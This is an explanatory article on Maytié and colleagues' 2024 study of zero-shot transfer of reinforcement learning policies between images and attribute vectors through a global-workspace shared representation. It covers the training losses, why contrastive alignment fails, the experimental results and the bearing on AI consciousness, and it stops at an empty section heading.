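# Zero-shot cross-modal transfer of reinforcement learning policies through a global workspace

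## The transfer problem and the theory behind the model

In *Zero-shot cross-modal transfer of Reinforcement Learning policies through a Global Workspace*, Maytié, Devillers and colleagues (2024) trained simulated agents on either images or lists of numbers describing the scene. The agents then did almost as well on the other kind of input with no further training. The team encoded both kinds of input in a shared representation modelled on global workspace theory, a theory of consciousness. The transfer failed when they trained that representation only by contrastive learning, the method behind OpenAI's image-and-text model CLIP.

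Three of the four authors, Léopold Maytié, Benjamin Devillers and Rufin VanRullen, worked at CerCo, a brain and cognition laboratory in Toulouse. The fourth, Alexandre Arnold, worked at Airbus AI Research. They posted the preprint on arXiv in March 2024, and the Reinforcement Learning Journal published the paper the same year.

### Why a policy does not carry over by itself

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Over many episodes, a training algorithm adjusts the agent to increase its total reward. The learned rule that turns an observation into an action is called a policy.

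A modality is a kind of input. The 2024 work uses two: images and attribute vectors, which are lists of numbers that directly describe the properties of a scene. In one of the two test environments, a robot has to reach a table on a simulated factory floor. The image shows the view from the robot in 128 by 128 pixels with three colour values each, or 49,152 numbers. The attribute vector has ten numbers, which give the robot's position and heading and the table's position, orientation and colour. The angles and the hue are each represented by a sine and a cosine.

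A policy trained on raw images cannot run on an attribute vector, because its input is 49,152 numbers and the vector has only ten. Compressing the image first can make the sizes match, but the numbers still mean different things. The compression is done by a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder turns the image into a short vector and a decoder rebuilds the image from it. "Variational" means that the encoder outputs a probability distribution over vectors instead of a single vector, which makes nearby vectors decode to similar images. The short vector is called the image's latent representation, and in the factory environment it also has ten numbers. A policy trained on attribute vectors would therefore run on it, but would produce nonsense, because the third number in one vector has no set relationship to the third number in the other.

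Zero-shot cross-modal transfer means training a policy on one modality and running it on another with no further training. Maytié and colleagues add an extra encoder for each modality. If *o*<sub>v</sub> is the latent representation of the image and *o*<sub>attr</sub> is the attribute vector, the encoders compute *z*<sub>v</sub> = *e*<sub>v</sub>(*o*<sub>v</sub>) and *z*<sub>attr</sub> = *e*<sub>attr</sub>(*o*<sub>attr</sub>), both in one shared space. A policy π that learned to act on *z*<sub>attr</sub> then has to act on *z*<sub>v</sub>, or the other way round. "Zero-shot" applies only to the policy, because the encoders are trained on both modalities, including some matched pairs, before the policy learns anything.

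The practical motive is robustness. A person crossing a dim room can rely on touch and hearing without learning the room again, but a robot that loses its camera usually cannot do the same. Silva and colleagues had already shown in 2020 that a policy trained on images could run on sound, using a method (AVAE) that links two variational autoencoders. Maytié and colleagues used an adapted version of AVAE as one of the baselines in their 2024 paper.

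### Global workspace theory

Bernard Baars introduced global workspace theory in 1988. He described the mind as many specialist modules, for vision, hearing, memory, movement and so on, which work independently and in parallel. They share a workspace of limited capacity, so they compete for entry. Attention selects what enters, based partly on how striking a signal is and partly on what the current task needs. The workspace then broadcasts the selected content to all the modules at once, and according to the theory this broadcast makes the content conscious. Baars compared the arrangement to a theatre. *Semi-supervised Multimodal Representation Learning through a Global Workspace* (Devillers, Maytié and VanRullen, 2023) retells the comparison with the specialists as both the actors on stage and the audience.

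Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues developed a neural version of the theory from 1998 onwards. Their workspace is a network of neurons with long-range connections, dense in prefrontal, parieto-temporal and cingulate cortex. Entry to the workspace is all-or-none. A weak stimulus activates only local circuits and goes unnoticed, while a strong or relevant one triggers self-sustaining activity across the whole network, which they call ignition.

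The evidence comes mostly from comparing brain activity with and without awareness of the same stimulus. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of consciousness science applied to AI, Butlin, Long and colleagues (2023) describe one such experiment on monkeys. The animals learned to look to one place if they had seen a faint stimulus and to another if they had not. Early visual activity depended on whether the stimulus was present. Late prefrontal activity matched the animal's answer, even when the animal reported a stimulus that wasn't there.

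Modules that use different internal codes can share a workspace only if its contents are in a common format. A policy needs such a format to accept more than one modality. This is the part of the theory that is useful for a robotics problem, and it has little to do with awareness.

### A plan for building one

*Deep Learning and the Global Workspace Theory* (VanRullen and Kanai, 2020; published in Trends in Neurosciences in 2021) proposed a way to turn the brain theory into a trainable network. The plan starts with two or more networks, or modules, already trained for separate tasks, each with its own latent space. Another latent space connects them and translates any module's code into any other's. It should have about as many dimensions as a single module's space, or somewhat more, but far fewer than all of them combined, so that it can't hold everything the modules encode.

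Matched examples across modalities are often scarce, so the plan relies on cycle consistency, a technique from machine translation. A sentence translated from French to Japanese and back should match the original. A network can train on this task without matched texts because meanings have a similar geometry in both languages, with "cat" close to "dog" and far from "machine" in each. VanRullen and Kanai proposed treating vision, language and motor control as if they were languages in this sense.

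In the theory, attention decides which modules connect to the workspace. The workspace sends out a query that reflects the current task, each module offers a key, and a match opens the connection. A very strong or surprising input carries a "master key". The workspace copies the connected module's vector and immediately translates it into the format of every other module. For example, when a person sees a tiger, the word "tiger" and a plan to flee form in the workspace at once, but the person starts running only if the motor module is connected at that moment. The translations also feed back into the workspace and keep reverberating there, which may be what ignition is.

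VanRullen and Kanai predicted several benefits, including transfer, "deploying one module's abilities onto another module's latent representation". The 2024 experiment is a small instance of that prediction, though how small is open to question. VanRullen and Kanai had asked how many modules it takes before joining modalities amounts to a global workspace, and they left that question open.

### What the 2024 model keeps and what it leaves out

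The model adapts one that Devillers and colleagues built for images and text to work with images and attribute vectors. It has specialist modules, a shared space and broadcast, meaning decoders that turn the shared representation back into each modality's own code. It uses four training objectives, or losses, to link these parts. The model has no competition through attention and no recurrent dynamics.

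Devillers and colleagues set two conditions for calling a two-modality network a workspace. The same scene must produce the same shared representation from either modality, and the shared representation must be able to inform each modality. Contrastive alignment, which makes the representations of matching inputs similar and those of non-matching inputs dissimilar, meets only the first condition. CLIP has encoders but no decoders, so it is not a workspace by this definition.

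The model implements some parts of the theory only minimally. It has a specialist module for images, the variational autoencoder, but no real specialist for attributes, which are only rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. Broadcast is even more limited. The decoders matter while the shared space is being trained, but once the policy runs, an encoder processes each observation, the policy turns the result into an action, and no module receives anything back. The experiment can therefore test whether training for broadcast produces better encoders, but not whether broadcasting helps an agent while it acts, which is closer to what Baars had in mind.

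The missing parts follow from the set-up. With two modalities, of which only one enters at a time, there is nothing to compete over, and Devillers and colleagues put attention aside for that reason. Recurrence would let the workspace hold a state over time and update it; the 2024 encoders are feed-forward and hold nothing. (An extension from 2026 adds an attention mechanism.)

Devillers and colleagues write that their findings "do not prove or disprove the GW theory", since their system does not fully implement it. They wrote this before the reinforcement learning work, but it still applies because the 2024 model adds neither of the missing parts. In a follow-up, *Multimodal Dreaming*, Maytié, Bertin Johannet and VanRullen (2025) let both modalities into the workspace together, at fixed equal weights, and added a recurrent network that predicts the workspace's next state. They say they neither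 commit to nor reject the theory's assumptions about consciousness. They take their result as support for the theory's relevance to higher-level cognition, but say it is not enough to validate the theory entirely.

### Would any of this bear on consciousness?

VanRullen and Kanai did raise the question for the full design. They distinguish access consciousness (information being available for reasoning and the control of action) from phenomenal consciousness (felt experience). A global workspace maps more naturally onto access consciousness. They thought it could "reasonably" count as a route to phenomenal consciousness too, but held that the matter is empirical and that the answer could depend heavily on the measure of consciousness used.

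A more systematic approach is to derive a checklist from the theories. VanRullen, Kanai and seventeen co-authors did this in the 2023 survey, which lists fourteen "indicator properties", four of them from workspace theory. They assumed computational functionalism, the view that carrying out the right computations is necessary and sufficient for consciousness, and treated a system with more of the indicators as a better candidate for consciousness. They concluded that no AI system of the time was a strong candidate, and they saw no obvious technical barrier to building one. The survey is older than the 2024 model, but the model is easy enough to compare with the indicators.

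| Indicator | What it requires | The 2024 model |
|---|---|---|
| GWT-1 | Several specialised systems able to work in parallel | Two modalities, only one with a trained network of its own |
| GWT-2 | A workspace of limited capacity, with selective attention | A compact shared space, no attention |
| GWT-3 | Workspace contents available to all modules | Decoders for both modalities, idle while the policy runs |
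| GWT-4 | Attention that depends on the system's state, so that the workspace can query modules in succession | Absent |

The agent does poorly on these indicators. Butlin and colleagues read GWT-3 as requiring information to flow back into the input modules and influence their processing, which does not happen here. They also suspect that GWT-1 alone does little to raise the probability of consciousness. The agent arguably satisfies the basic part of another indicator, agency, but only because it learned by reinforcement, and so does any program that learned a video game that way. Even the full VanRullen–Kanai plan got a qualified verdict in the survey because, although it includes the bottleneck, the broadcast and the state-dependent selection, it was a roadmap and not a working system, and nobody had shown how to train its attention.

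Butlin, Long, VanRullen and others returned to the method in *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025), published in Trends in Cognitive Sciences. They use the indicators to inform degrees of belief (credences) about whether a given system is conscious. According to *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), which builds on the same tradition, the 2025 paper sets out the method more formally and argues that it can extend to theories outside computational functionalism.

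The first doubts about the checklist concern workspace theory itself. Higher-order theorists hold that a state is conscious only if the brain also represents or monitors that state, and they think broadcast can occur without awareness. They cite a 2006 experiment by Lau and Passingham in which people identified briefly flashed shapes under two masking conditions. Accuracy was the same in both, but in one condition people more often said they had seen the shape and not just guessed. If awareness can change while performance stays the same, studies linking ignition to awareness may have been measuring performance instead. On the higher-order view, a machine could fully satisfy all four workspace indicators without being conscious.

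Another worry is that what indicates consciousness in people may not indicate it in machines. Butlin and colleagues concede that nobody knows how closely a workspace must resemble the human one. The Transmitter essay *Babies, bees and bots: On the hunt for markers of consciousness* discusses the "global effect", a brain response used as a marker of consciousness in adults. Its author has used this marker to study human development, but thinks that finding it in an AI system would be little or no evidence of consciousness. This seems right for a single marker taken out of context. The objection is weaker against a set of indicators tied to a theory, though only for someone who already finds the theory somewhat plausible.

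Others reject the starting assumption. *Can we assess consciousness in AI?* weighs the indicators against biological naturalism, the view that consciousness depends on living matter, and questions whether anyone is in a position to judge that a particular AI is conscious. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) accepts the indicators as evidence about mechanisms but also requires a subject to have the experience. On this account, a system with many indicators and a replaceable causal history would be a "perfect mirror".

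Eric Schwitzgebel, who co-wrote both indicator papers, is hardly more confident than the critics. In *AI and Consciousness* he says that advanced systems might be as richly conscious as ordinary humans within five to thirty years, but that the experts do not know.

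## How the shared space is trained and why it should allow transfer

Maytié and colleagues trained the system in stages, freezing each part before training the next. They first collected scenes from both environments. In Factory, the environment with the robot and the table, they gathered 200,000 scenes, all with the table at least partly in view. In Simple Shapes, where the agent moves and turns a coloured shape on a black background, they sampled 500,000 scenes uniformly.

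The variational autoencoder learns from the images alone. It reduces each image to ten numbers in Factory and twelve in Simple Shapes. Later stages receive only this code, so they cannot recover any detail it omits. To check what the codes represented, the team changed one number at a time and decoded the result. In Factory, the decoded images varied in the robot's position and heading and in the table's position, rotation and colour. The attribute vectors (eleven numbers in Simple Shapes) need only rescaling.

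Next, each modality gets an encoder into the shared space and a decoder out of it. These are plain feed-forward networks, with five hidden layers of 512 units in Factory and three of 128 in Simple Shapes. The image decoder, *d*<sub>v</sub>, rebuilds the autoencoder's code rather than the pixels. The two encoders, *e*<sub>v</sub> and *e*<sub>attr</sub>, share no weights, and nothing in the architecture makes their outputs comparable, so the space becomes shared only through training.

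The team then freezes the encoders and trains a policy on the encodings of one modality, using proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. At test time, they switch to the other modality's encoder and keep the policy unchanged. Without freezing, the reward could alter the image encoder during policy training. The image encodings would then drift away from the attribute encodings, and a policy trained on one would no longer work with the other.

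### The four losses

Training adjusts the encoders and decoders to reduce the losses, each of which measures a different kind of error. Below, *L*<sub>v</sub> is the mean squared difference between two image codes. *L*<sub>attr</sub> is the same for attribute vectors, but in Simple Shapes it also includes a classification error for the type of shape.

The translation loss encodes a scene from one modality, decodes it into the other, and compares the result with the true counterpart:

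*L*<sub>tr</sub> = ½ [ *L*<sub>attr</sub>(*d*<sub>attr</sub>(*e*<sub>v</sub>(*o*<sub>v</sub>)), *o*<sub>attr</sub>) + *L*<sub>v</sub>(*d*<sub>v</sub>(*e*<sub>attr</sub>(*o*<sub>attr</sub>)), *o*<sub>v</sub>) ]

The contrastive loss compares encodings directly and uses no decoder. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP with it in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. Take a batch of *N* matched pairs, and let *s*<sub>ij</sub> be the cosine similarity between the encoding of image *i* and that of attribute vector *j*, meaning their dot product after each has been scaled to length 1. Then

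*L*<sub>cont</sub> = −(1/2*N*) Σ<sub>i</sub> [ log( exp(*s*<sub>ii</sub>/τ) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(*s*<sub>ij</sub>/τ) ) + log( exp(*s*<sub>ii</sub>/τ) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(*s*<sub>ji</sub>/τ) ) ]

This loss is low when each image is more similar to its own attribute vector than to the others in the batch, and each attribute vector is more similar to its own image than to the other images. The temperature τ controls how much the most similar mismatched pairs contribute to the loss.

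The demi-cycle loss sends a scene into the shared space and straight back to the modality it came from:

*L*<sub>dcy</sub> = ½ [ *L*<sub>v</sub>(*d*<sub>v</sub>(*e*<sub>v</sub>(*o*<sub>v</sub>)), *o*<sub>v</sub>) + *L*<sub>attr</sub>(*d*<sub>attr</sub>(*e*<sub>attr</sub>(*o*<sub>attr</sub>)), *o*<sub>attr</sub>) ]

The full-cycle loss translates a scene into the other modality, translates it back, and compares the result with the original:

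*L*<sub>cy</sub> = ½ [ *L*<sub>v</sub>(*d*<sub>v</sub>(*e*<sub>attr</sub>(*d*<sub>attr</sub>(*e*<sub>v</sub>(*o*<sub>v</sub>)))), *o*<sub>v</sub>) + *L*<sub>attr</sub>(*d*<sub>attr</sub>(*e*<sub>v</sub>(*d*<sub>v</sub>(*e*<sub>attr</sub>(*o*<sub>attr</sub>)))), *o*<sub>attr</sub>) ]

Training minimises a weighted sum, with weights that the team sets by hand:

*L*<sub>GW</sub> = α*L*<sub>tr</sub> + β*L*<sub>cont</sub> + γ*L*<sub>dcy</sub> + θ*L*<sub>cy</sub>

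Translation and contrastive alignment need paired data, because both compare a scene's image with its attribute vector. The two cycle losses compare an input only with itself, so they can also use unpaired images and attribute vectors.

### Why some pairs are still necessary

Cycle losses can't determine which image goes with which attribute vector. Devillers and colleagues explain this with a toy problem, matching the letters a, b, c to the numbers 1, 2, 3. Any one-to-one matching can give zero cycle loss. If a maps to 2 and 2 maps back to a, the loss is zero even if a should have been matched with 1. Two labelled examples, a with 1 and c with 3, are enough to determine the whole matching, because only 2 is left for b.

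The same thing can happen with scenes. Suppose a network translated every image correctly except that it swapped left and right in the attribute vector, and swapped them again on the way back. Both cycle losses could be zero. The statistics of the data wouldn't reveal the error, because in Simple Shapes the left and right halves of the frame are equally likely. A policy trained on attribute vectors would push the shape the wrong way when it ran on images. A modest number of matched pairs rules this out, and the cycle losses can then extend the correct matching to unpaired scenes.

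### How the losses support one another

Devillers and colleagues treat each loss as a way to approach an ideal property. Translation and the two kinds of cycle consistency hold when the corresponding reconstruction is exact. Alignment holds when matching inputs have the same encoding and non-matching inputs have different ones. Four relations link these properties for paired samples.

| If these hold | Then so does | Why |
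|---|---|---|
| Translation | Full-cycle consistency | Each translation is exact, so the return trip starts from the true counterpart |
| Translation and alignment | Demi-cycle consistency | The image's encoding equals its partner's, which already decodes to the right image code |
| Translation and demi-cycle consistency, with an injective decoder | Alignment | Derived below |
| Alignment and demi-cycle consistency | Translation | The image's encoding equals its partner's, which already decodes to the right attribute vector |

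The third row matters most for transfer, because it gets a common encoding out of decoding alone. Take one scene with image code *o*<sub>v</sub> and attribute vector *o*<sub>attr</sub>. If translation is exact,

*d*<sub>attr</sub>(*e*<sub>v</sub>(*o*<sub>v</sub>)) = *o*<sub>attr</sub>

and if the demi-cycle is exact,

*d*<sub>attr</sub>(*e*<sub>attr</sub>(*o*<sub>attr</sub>)) = *o*<sub>attr</sub>

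The same decoder therefore gives the same output for both encodings. If *d*<sub>attr</sub> is injective, meaning it never gives the same output for two different inputs, then *e*<sub>v</sub>(*o*<sub>v</sub>) = *e*<sub>attr</sub>(*o*<sub>attr</sub>). The same argument works with *d*<sub>v</sub>. A policy that receives only this shared encoding must then behave identically whichever modality produced it.

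The weak point is that training does not guarantee injectivity. In Factory, the ten attribute numbers describe only seven independent quantities, because the hue and each angle are encoded as two numbers each. A decoder with ten inputs could therefore be insensitive to some directions in the shared space and still produce every valid attribute vector. The two encodings of a scene could then differ along a direction that affects neither decoder's output but does affect the policy. This is a good reason to keep the contrastive loss, which penalises such differences when they change the angle between the encodings.

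Devillers and colleagues tested the relation on Simple Shapes by training models with only the translation and demi-cycle losses. On new scenes, the encodings matched better than after training on translation alone, but less well than with an explicit contrastive loss. They measured matching with the contrastive loss itself, which favoured models trained on it. Still, the result suggests that decoding pulls the encodings together without making them identical.

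### What makes it a workspace

A model meets the two conditions that Devillers and colleagues set for a workspace if it is trained for alignment and at least one of the other three properties, which train the decoders. CLIP does not meet them because it is trained only for alignment.

Training on translation alone also fails to ensure a shared space, even with full cycles added. The image encoder then feeds only the attribute decoder, and the attribute encoder feeds only the image decoder. Each encoder-decoder pair can learn its own code, so the network may have two separate latent spaces. Adding the demi-cycle loss trains each decoder on the outputs of both encoders.

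An argument that contrastive alignment is bad for transfer must rest on what the contrastive loss leaves undetermined. It would be circular to argue that CLIP-like models fail because they don't meet the definition of a workspace.

### What contrastive alignment leaves open

The contrastive loss does not constrain the length of the encoded vectors. For example, suppose an image is encoded as (1, 0) and the matching attribute vector as (3, 0). Both point the same way, so their cosine similarity is 1, a perfect match under the contrastive loss. But a policy that moves left if the first number is above 2 and right otherwise would move right on the image and left on the attribute vector, although the scene is the same.

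Add a decoder that reads the object's position from the first number, and let the true position be 2.5. The squared error is 2.25 for the image and 0.25 for the attribute vector, and both errors vanish only when both encodings have 2.5 in first place. At that point the policy acts the same way on both. (A decoder that read only the direction of the vector would not be injective, and the lengths could still differ.)

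Scaling every encoding to length 1 before the policy receives it would fix this problem, but the directions may not match either. CLIP's image and text vectors tend to lie in separate regions of their common space, a pattern called the modality gap. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (Yi, Douady and Chen, 2025) proves that the loss reaches its minimum when matching vectors coincide, provided the encoders can produce any arrangement of vectors, so in principle the gap shouldn't exist. The paper also proves that matching pairs can't align perfectly if the two modalities collapse into different subspaces, and it reports signs of such a collapse in CLIP.

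Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026), in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, attribute the modality gap to the contrastive loss itself. They gave two encoders identical starting weights and trained them on differently distorted views of the same handwritten digits. The two sets of vectors overlapped at the start and, at a temperature of 0.01, separated immediately. They argue that with independent encoders, the loss can push non-matching vectors apart by moving one modality away from the other. This account is at least partly compatible with that of Yi and colleagues, who describe the best possible solution rather than what actually happens during training.

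Retrieval can tolerate a gap because it only ranks candidates by similarity, and the right caption can rank first even if every caption is far from the image. A policy takes the coordinates themselves as input, so a gap could affect its actions. It is uncertain whether a gap would appear in a space of only ten or twelve dimensions, the sizes Devillers and colleagues used. Mager and colleagues cite one group that found no gap in low dimensions and another that found solutions with a gap on a three-dimensional sphere.

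The contrastive loss also does not determine how much detail the encodings keep, because matching requires only enough information to tell scenes apart. If every table in a batch had a distinct colour, colour alone would identify every pair, and the encoders could drop the table's position, which the robot needs. *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (Robinson, Sun and colleagues, 2021) proves, in an idealised setting with a single encoder, that for any given feature, an encoder that discards it and another that keeps it can both reach the minimum loss.

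Their proof assumes that each feature is rich enough to spread the encodings over the whole sphere. Hue is a single angle, so a smooth encoder that kept only hue would leave most of the sphere empty and have a higher loss. The tendency still appears in practice. Robinson and colleagues trained 33 encoders on images that varied in colour, shape and texture, and those with lower contrastive loss represented colour better but shape and texture worse. *Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume* (2026) summarises earlier work as finding that even a few bits of an easy feature can prevent a network from learning a harder one.

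Changing the temperature does not easily solve the problem. Robinson and colleagues found that lowering it improved results for shape and texture but worsened them for colour, and Mager and colleagues found that low temperatures cause the gap.

*Toward Structural Multimodal Representations* (2026) splits each input into a part shared across modalities and an independent part private to one modality, and proves that contrastive training does not push encoders to keep the private part. *Can multimodal representation learning by alignment preserve modality-specific information?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for linear models, though it treats alignment as a regression problem. Losing private information is probably the lesser worry here, because when the table is in view, both the image and the attribute vector give its position, so the information the robot needs is shared. The greater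 worry is that the encoders lose shared detail that they don't need for matching.

Decoders counter this by making the encodings carry enough to rebuild the input, but they may not prevent it entirely. In *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning*, Bleeker, Hendriksen and colleagues (2024) added meaningless identifiers to images and their captions. A fine-tuned CLIP and a smaller model trained from scratch both came to rely mainly on the identifiers. Adding a decoding objective improved performance but only partly removed the shortcut. Their decoder had less to rebuild than those in the workspace model, which rebuild both modalities. Still, a squared error weighs each detail by its effect on the numbers being rebuilt, regardless of its importance to the task.

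### Where the proof stops

The four relations hold exactly only when the losses are zero, and only for the paired samples. Real training leaves some error, and the policy is then used on scenes that were not in the training set. A small mismatch between encodings is usually harmless, but it can change the action near a threshold like the one in the example. A different action changes what the agent observes next, so errors can build up over an episode.

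In Factory, exact translation from image to attributes is impossible when the robot faces away from the table, because the attribute vector still gives the table's position and the image does not. Devillers and colleagues expected the demi-cycle loss to make a workspace keep all the information in its modalities, not just what they share. But if the attribute encoding keeps the position of a table that is out of view, it can't equal the image encoding, and the proof of a common vector no longer applies. The encoders also weren't trained on this case. Every training scene in Factory had the table at least partly in view, but the robot starts each episode facing a random direction.

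## The policy-transfer experiments in two simulated environments

*Zero-shot cross-modal transfer of Reinforcement Learning policies through a Global Workspace* evaluates policy transfer in two environments that differ mainly in how much of the scene an image shows. In Simple Shapes, the image and the attribute vector both describe the whole scene, but in Factory the camera can miss the table, which makes switching modality a harder test.

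### Simple Shapes

Devillers and colleagues built Simple Shapes as a fixed dataset. The 2024 team turned it into a task by letting an agent move the shape, and Maytié and colleagues reused that task in *Multimodal Dreaming*. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels and shows an egg, an isosceles triangle or a diamond, drawn so that its orientation is unambiguous. The eight attributes are the type of shape, its size, two position coordinates, its rotation and three colour values. These are encoded as eleven numbers, because the type takes three and the rotation takes two.

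Every episode starts with a random shape in a random position and orientation. The agent has to bring it to the centre of the image, at (16, 16), pointing up. It has six actions: move the shape one pixel left, right, up or down, or turn it by π/32 radians (5.625 degrees) in either direction. At each step the reward is

*r* = −√((*x* − 16)² + (*y* − 16)²) − 10|θ|

where θ is the smallest angle, in radians, between the shape's orientation and upright. The episode ends at the goal with no bonus. The reward is never positive, so the agent can only limit its losses by getting there quickly.

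A shape at (10, 8), turned 90 degrees from upright, is 6 pixels from the centre in one direction and 8 in the other, so its distance from the centre is √(36 + 64) = 10. The angle of π/2 subtracts another 15.7, making the reward about −25.7. Reaching the goal takes 6 + 8 = 14 moves and 90/5.625 = 16 turns, or 30 actions. Each turn improves the reward by 0.98 and each move by only 0.71 on average, so the best plan is to turn the shape first. Counting the reward after each action, this plan gives a total reward of about −343, against −403 for moving first. An agent that did nothing would receive −25.7 at every step.

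### Factory

Factory is a shop floor in the robotics simulator Webots, with a Tiago robot and a table. In Devillers and colleagues' earlier version, the camera stayed fixed and only the table changed. In the 2024 version, the agent sees from the robot's viewpoint, so the whole image changes as the robot moves.

The robot starts near the centre, facing a random direction, and has to reach the table. In one step it can drive up to 5 centimetres forwards or backwards and turn by up to π/16 radians (11.25 degrees). The reward is minus the distance to the table in metres, minus ten times the angle in radians between the robot's heading and the direction of the table. Hitting a wall or another object ends the episode with a penalty of 10,000. Reaching the table also ends the episode, but earns no bonus.

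The angle affects the reward far more than the distance does. A robot 3 metres from the table and facing directly away from it gets a reward of −3 − 31.4 = −34.4. Sixteen steps of turning at the maximum rate raise this to −3, and the drive then takes up to 60 steps with a much smaller penalty per step. The team designed the reward this way so that an agent with only a camera would first turn to find the table and then drive to it.

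### The models and their training data

Two unimodal policies serve as reference points, one acting directly on the image code and the other on the attribute vector. All other policies act on a shared representation from one of four models. Three of these models use the same kind of encoder and differ in the weights on the four losses.

| Model | Setting | Translation | Contrastive | Demi-cycle | Full cycle |
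|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace model | Factory, full data | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| Workspace model | Factory, low data | 1 | 0.1 | 5 | 5 |
| Workspace model | Simple Shapes, full data | 1 | 0.1 | 5 | 5 |
| Workspace model | Simple Shapes, low data | 1 | 0.1 | 10 | 10 |
| Workspace without cycles | All four | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| CLIP-like baseline | All four | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The workspace without cycles still learns to translate, but only from paired data. The CLIP-like baseline has no decoders. The fourth model is AVAE, which has its own architecture and loss.

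The team trained each model in two data regimes. In the full regime, every scene is paired, which gives 500,000 pairs in Simple Shapes and 200,000 in Factory. The low regime keeps 5,000 pairs in Simple Shapes (1%) and 50,000 in Factory (25%). The cycle losses still use every image and attribute vector in the low regime, and the image autoencoder trains on all the images in both regimes.

### The earlier method, AVAE

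The procedure of freezing a shared representation and then training a policy on it is older than the workspace model. Silva, Vasco and colleagues (2019), in *Playing Games in the Dark*, which appeared in conference proceedings in 2020, used it with an associative variational autoencoder, or AVAE. Besides the losses of its two autoencoders, AVAE has a term that pulls the two codes for the same scene together. Written as a loss to minimise, the whole is

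*L*<sub>AVAE</sub> = *L*<sub>VAE</sub>(*x*) + *L*<sub>VAE</sub>(*y*) + λ KL\*[ *q*(*z*|*x*) ‖ *q*(*z*|*y*) ]

The first two terms train each autoencoder to rebuild its input and keep its codes close to a standard bell curve. The last term, with weight λ, is a symmetric Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. It is zero only if both encoders give the same distribution. For two bell curves of equal width, it grows with the square of the distance between their centres. Unlike the contrastive loss, it therefore penalises a difference in length between two codes.

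Silva and colleagues tested the method on images and sound. In the first task, an agent swings a pendulum upright while the pendulum's tip emits a constant tone. Three microphones pick up the tone's frequency and amplitude, which vary with the tip's motion and distance. A policy trained on images received an average reward of −2.00 when run on sound, compared with −1.41 for a policy trained directly on sound and −6.30 for an untrained agent.

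The second task was Hyperhot, a shooting game similar to Space Invaders, in which enemies and bullets emit tones. The agents won the following shares of their games.

| Agent | Games won |
|---|---|
| Trained on raw images, run on images | 75.0% |
| Trained on AVAE codes of images, run on images | 43.2% |
| Trained on AVAE codes of images, run on sound | 36.1% |
| Trained on raw sound, run on sound | 27.3% |
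| Untrained | 8.3% |

Switching to sound lowered performance by about 7 percentage points, but the agent using AVAE codes of images was already 32 points behind the one using raw images. A weak shared representation can therefore look like failed transfer unless the policy is also tested on the modality it was trained on. The 2024 team ran this test for every model and tested transfer in both directions, whereas Silva and colleagues had tested it only from images to sound.

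For comparison, the 2024 team used a version of AVAE with an image half that matched the architecture of their own image autoencoder, and they replaced its sound half with a network for attribute vectors. The shared code had 12 numbers in Simple Shapes and 40 in Factory. They trained AVAE only on paired data, as in the original method.

### Results on the modality used for training

The team presents its results as bar charts of the average return per episode minus the return of a random policy. Zero therefore means chance level, and a negative value means a harmful strategy, such as repeatedly driving into walls.

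In Simple Shapes, the two unimodal policies served as the upper reference level. In Factory, the policy trained on attribute vectors did better than the one trained on image codes, as expected, since the table can be out of the camera's view.

With full data, policies that used the workspace model and were trained and tested on the same modality did about as well as the unimodal attribute policy in both environments. The workspace without cycles gave similar results. AVAE matched them in Simple Shapes but did worse in Factory. The CLIP-like baseline did poorly in both environments.

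In Factory, the workspace model also largely removed the disadvantage of using images. A policy trained on the workspace encoding of images did better than one trained on the image codes. The team calls this multimodal grounding and describes the encoding as richer and more informative for the task. Learning to translate into attributes probably rearranges the information in the image code into something closer to positions and angles, which a policy can learn from more easily. The encoding can't contain more information about the current scene than the image code, which is the encoder's only input.

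With little data, every model except the full workspace model got worse on at least one of the two modalities. This is good evidence that the cycle losses help, since the workspace model without them has the same architecture and is trained on the same pairs.

The CLIP-like baseline's poor performance at this stage limits what can be concluded from its transfer results. If a policy can't do the task well on the encodings it was trained on, its failure on the other modality is weak evidence about whether the two sets of encodings match. They could match perfectly and both lack the shape's exact position. The poor performance does show that this contrastive training produced encodings that were bad for control in these environments. It doesn't show that contrastive training is bad for control in general, since *Geometric Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning* (Poklukar, Vasco and colleagues,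 2022) reports good results in reinforcement learning with a missing modality, using a different contrastive loss.

### Results after switching modality

With the workspace model, policies transferred between attribute vectors and images with almost no loss in performance, in both directions and in all four settings. With AVAE, policies transferred well only in Simple Shapes with full data. With the CLIP-like baseline and the workspace without cycles, they did not transfer well in any setting.

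The most informative failure came from the workspace without cycles when all the data were paired. Its policies did nearly as well as possible on the modality they were trained on, so its encodings held what the task needed, but the policies did not work with the other encoder. Unlike the CLIP-like result, this points to a mismatch between the two sets of encodings. A likely cause is the missing demi-cycle loss. Without it, the two directions of translation can end up using different codes, and only the contrastive loss, with a weight of just 0.1, aligns the encoders. A larger weight might have helped, but the paper lists only this value.

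This failure also complicates the team's emphasis on broadcast. The workspace without cycles counts as a workspace by Devillers and colleagues' definition, and AVAE arguably does too, since it aligns its codes and rebuilds each input from them. Neither transferred reliably. Training for broadcast may be necessary for transfer in these tasks, but some ways of doing it aren't sufficient.

The team's summary is hard to reconcile with the transfer results. They write that purely supervised training can produce a workspace in Simple Shapes when all the data are paired, and that the cycle losses help in all other cases. But they also report that the workspace trained without cycle losses did not transfer policies in any of the four settings, including Simple Shapes with fully paired data. Perhaps the summary refers only to policies trained and tested on the same modality. Even then, singling out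 Simple Shapes is a little odd, because the same model also did well on a single modality in Factory with full data.

AVAE's failure in the low regime of Simple Shapes mostly shows the value of unpaired data. AVAE learned from only 5,000 pairs, while the workspace model had an image autoencoder trained on 500,000 images and cycle losses that used all the unpaired data. A version of AVAE could perhaps use unpaired data too, since its reconstruction terms need no pairs. Factory with full data is a fairer comparison because both models had all 200,000 pairs. AVAE also did worse there, but it had already done worse before the switch, so part of the deficit probably comes from the representation rather than the transfer.

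### How Factory transfer can work with the table out of view

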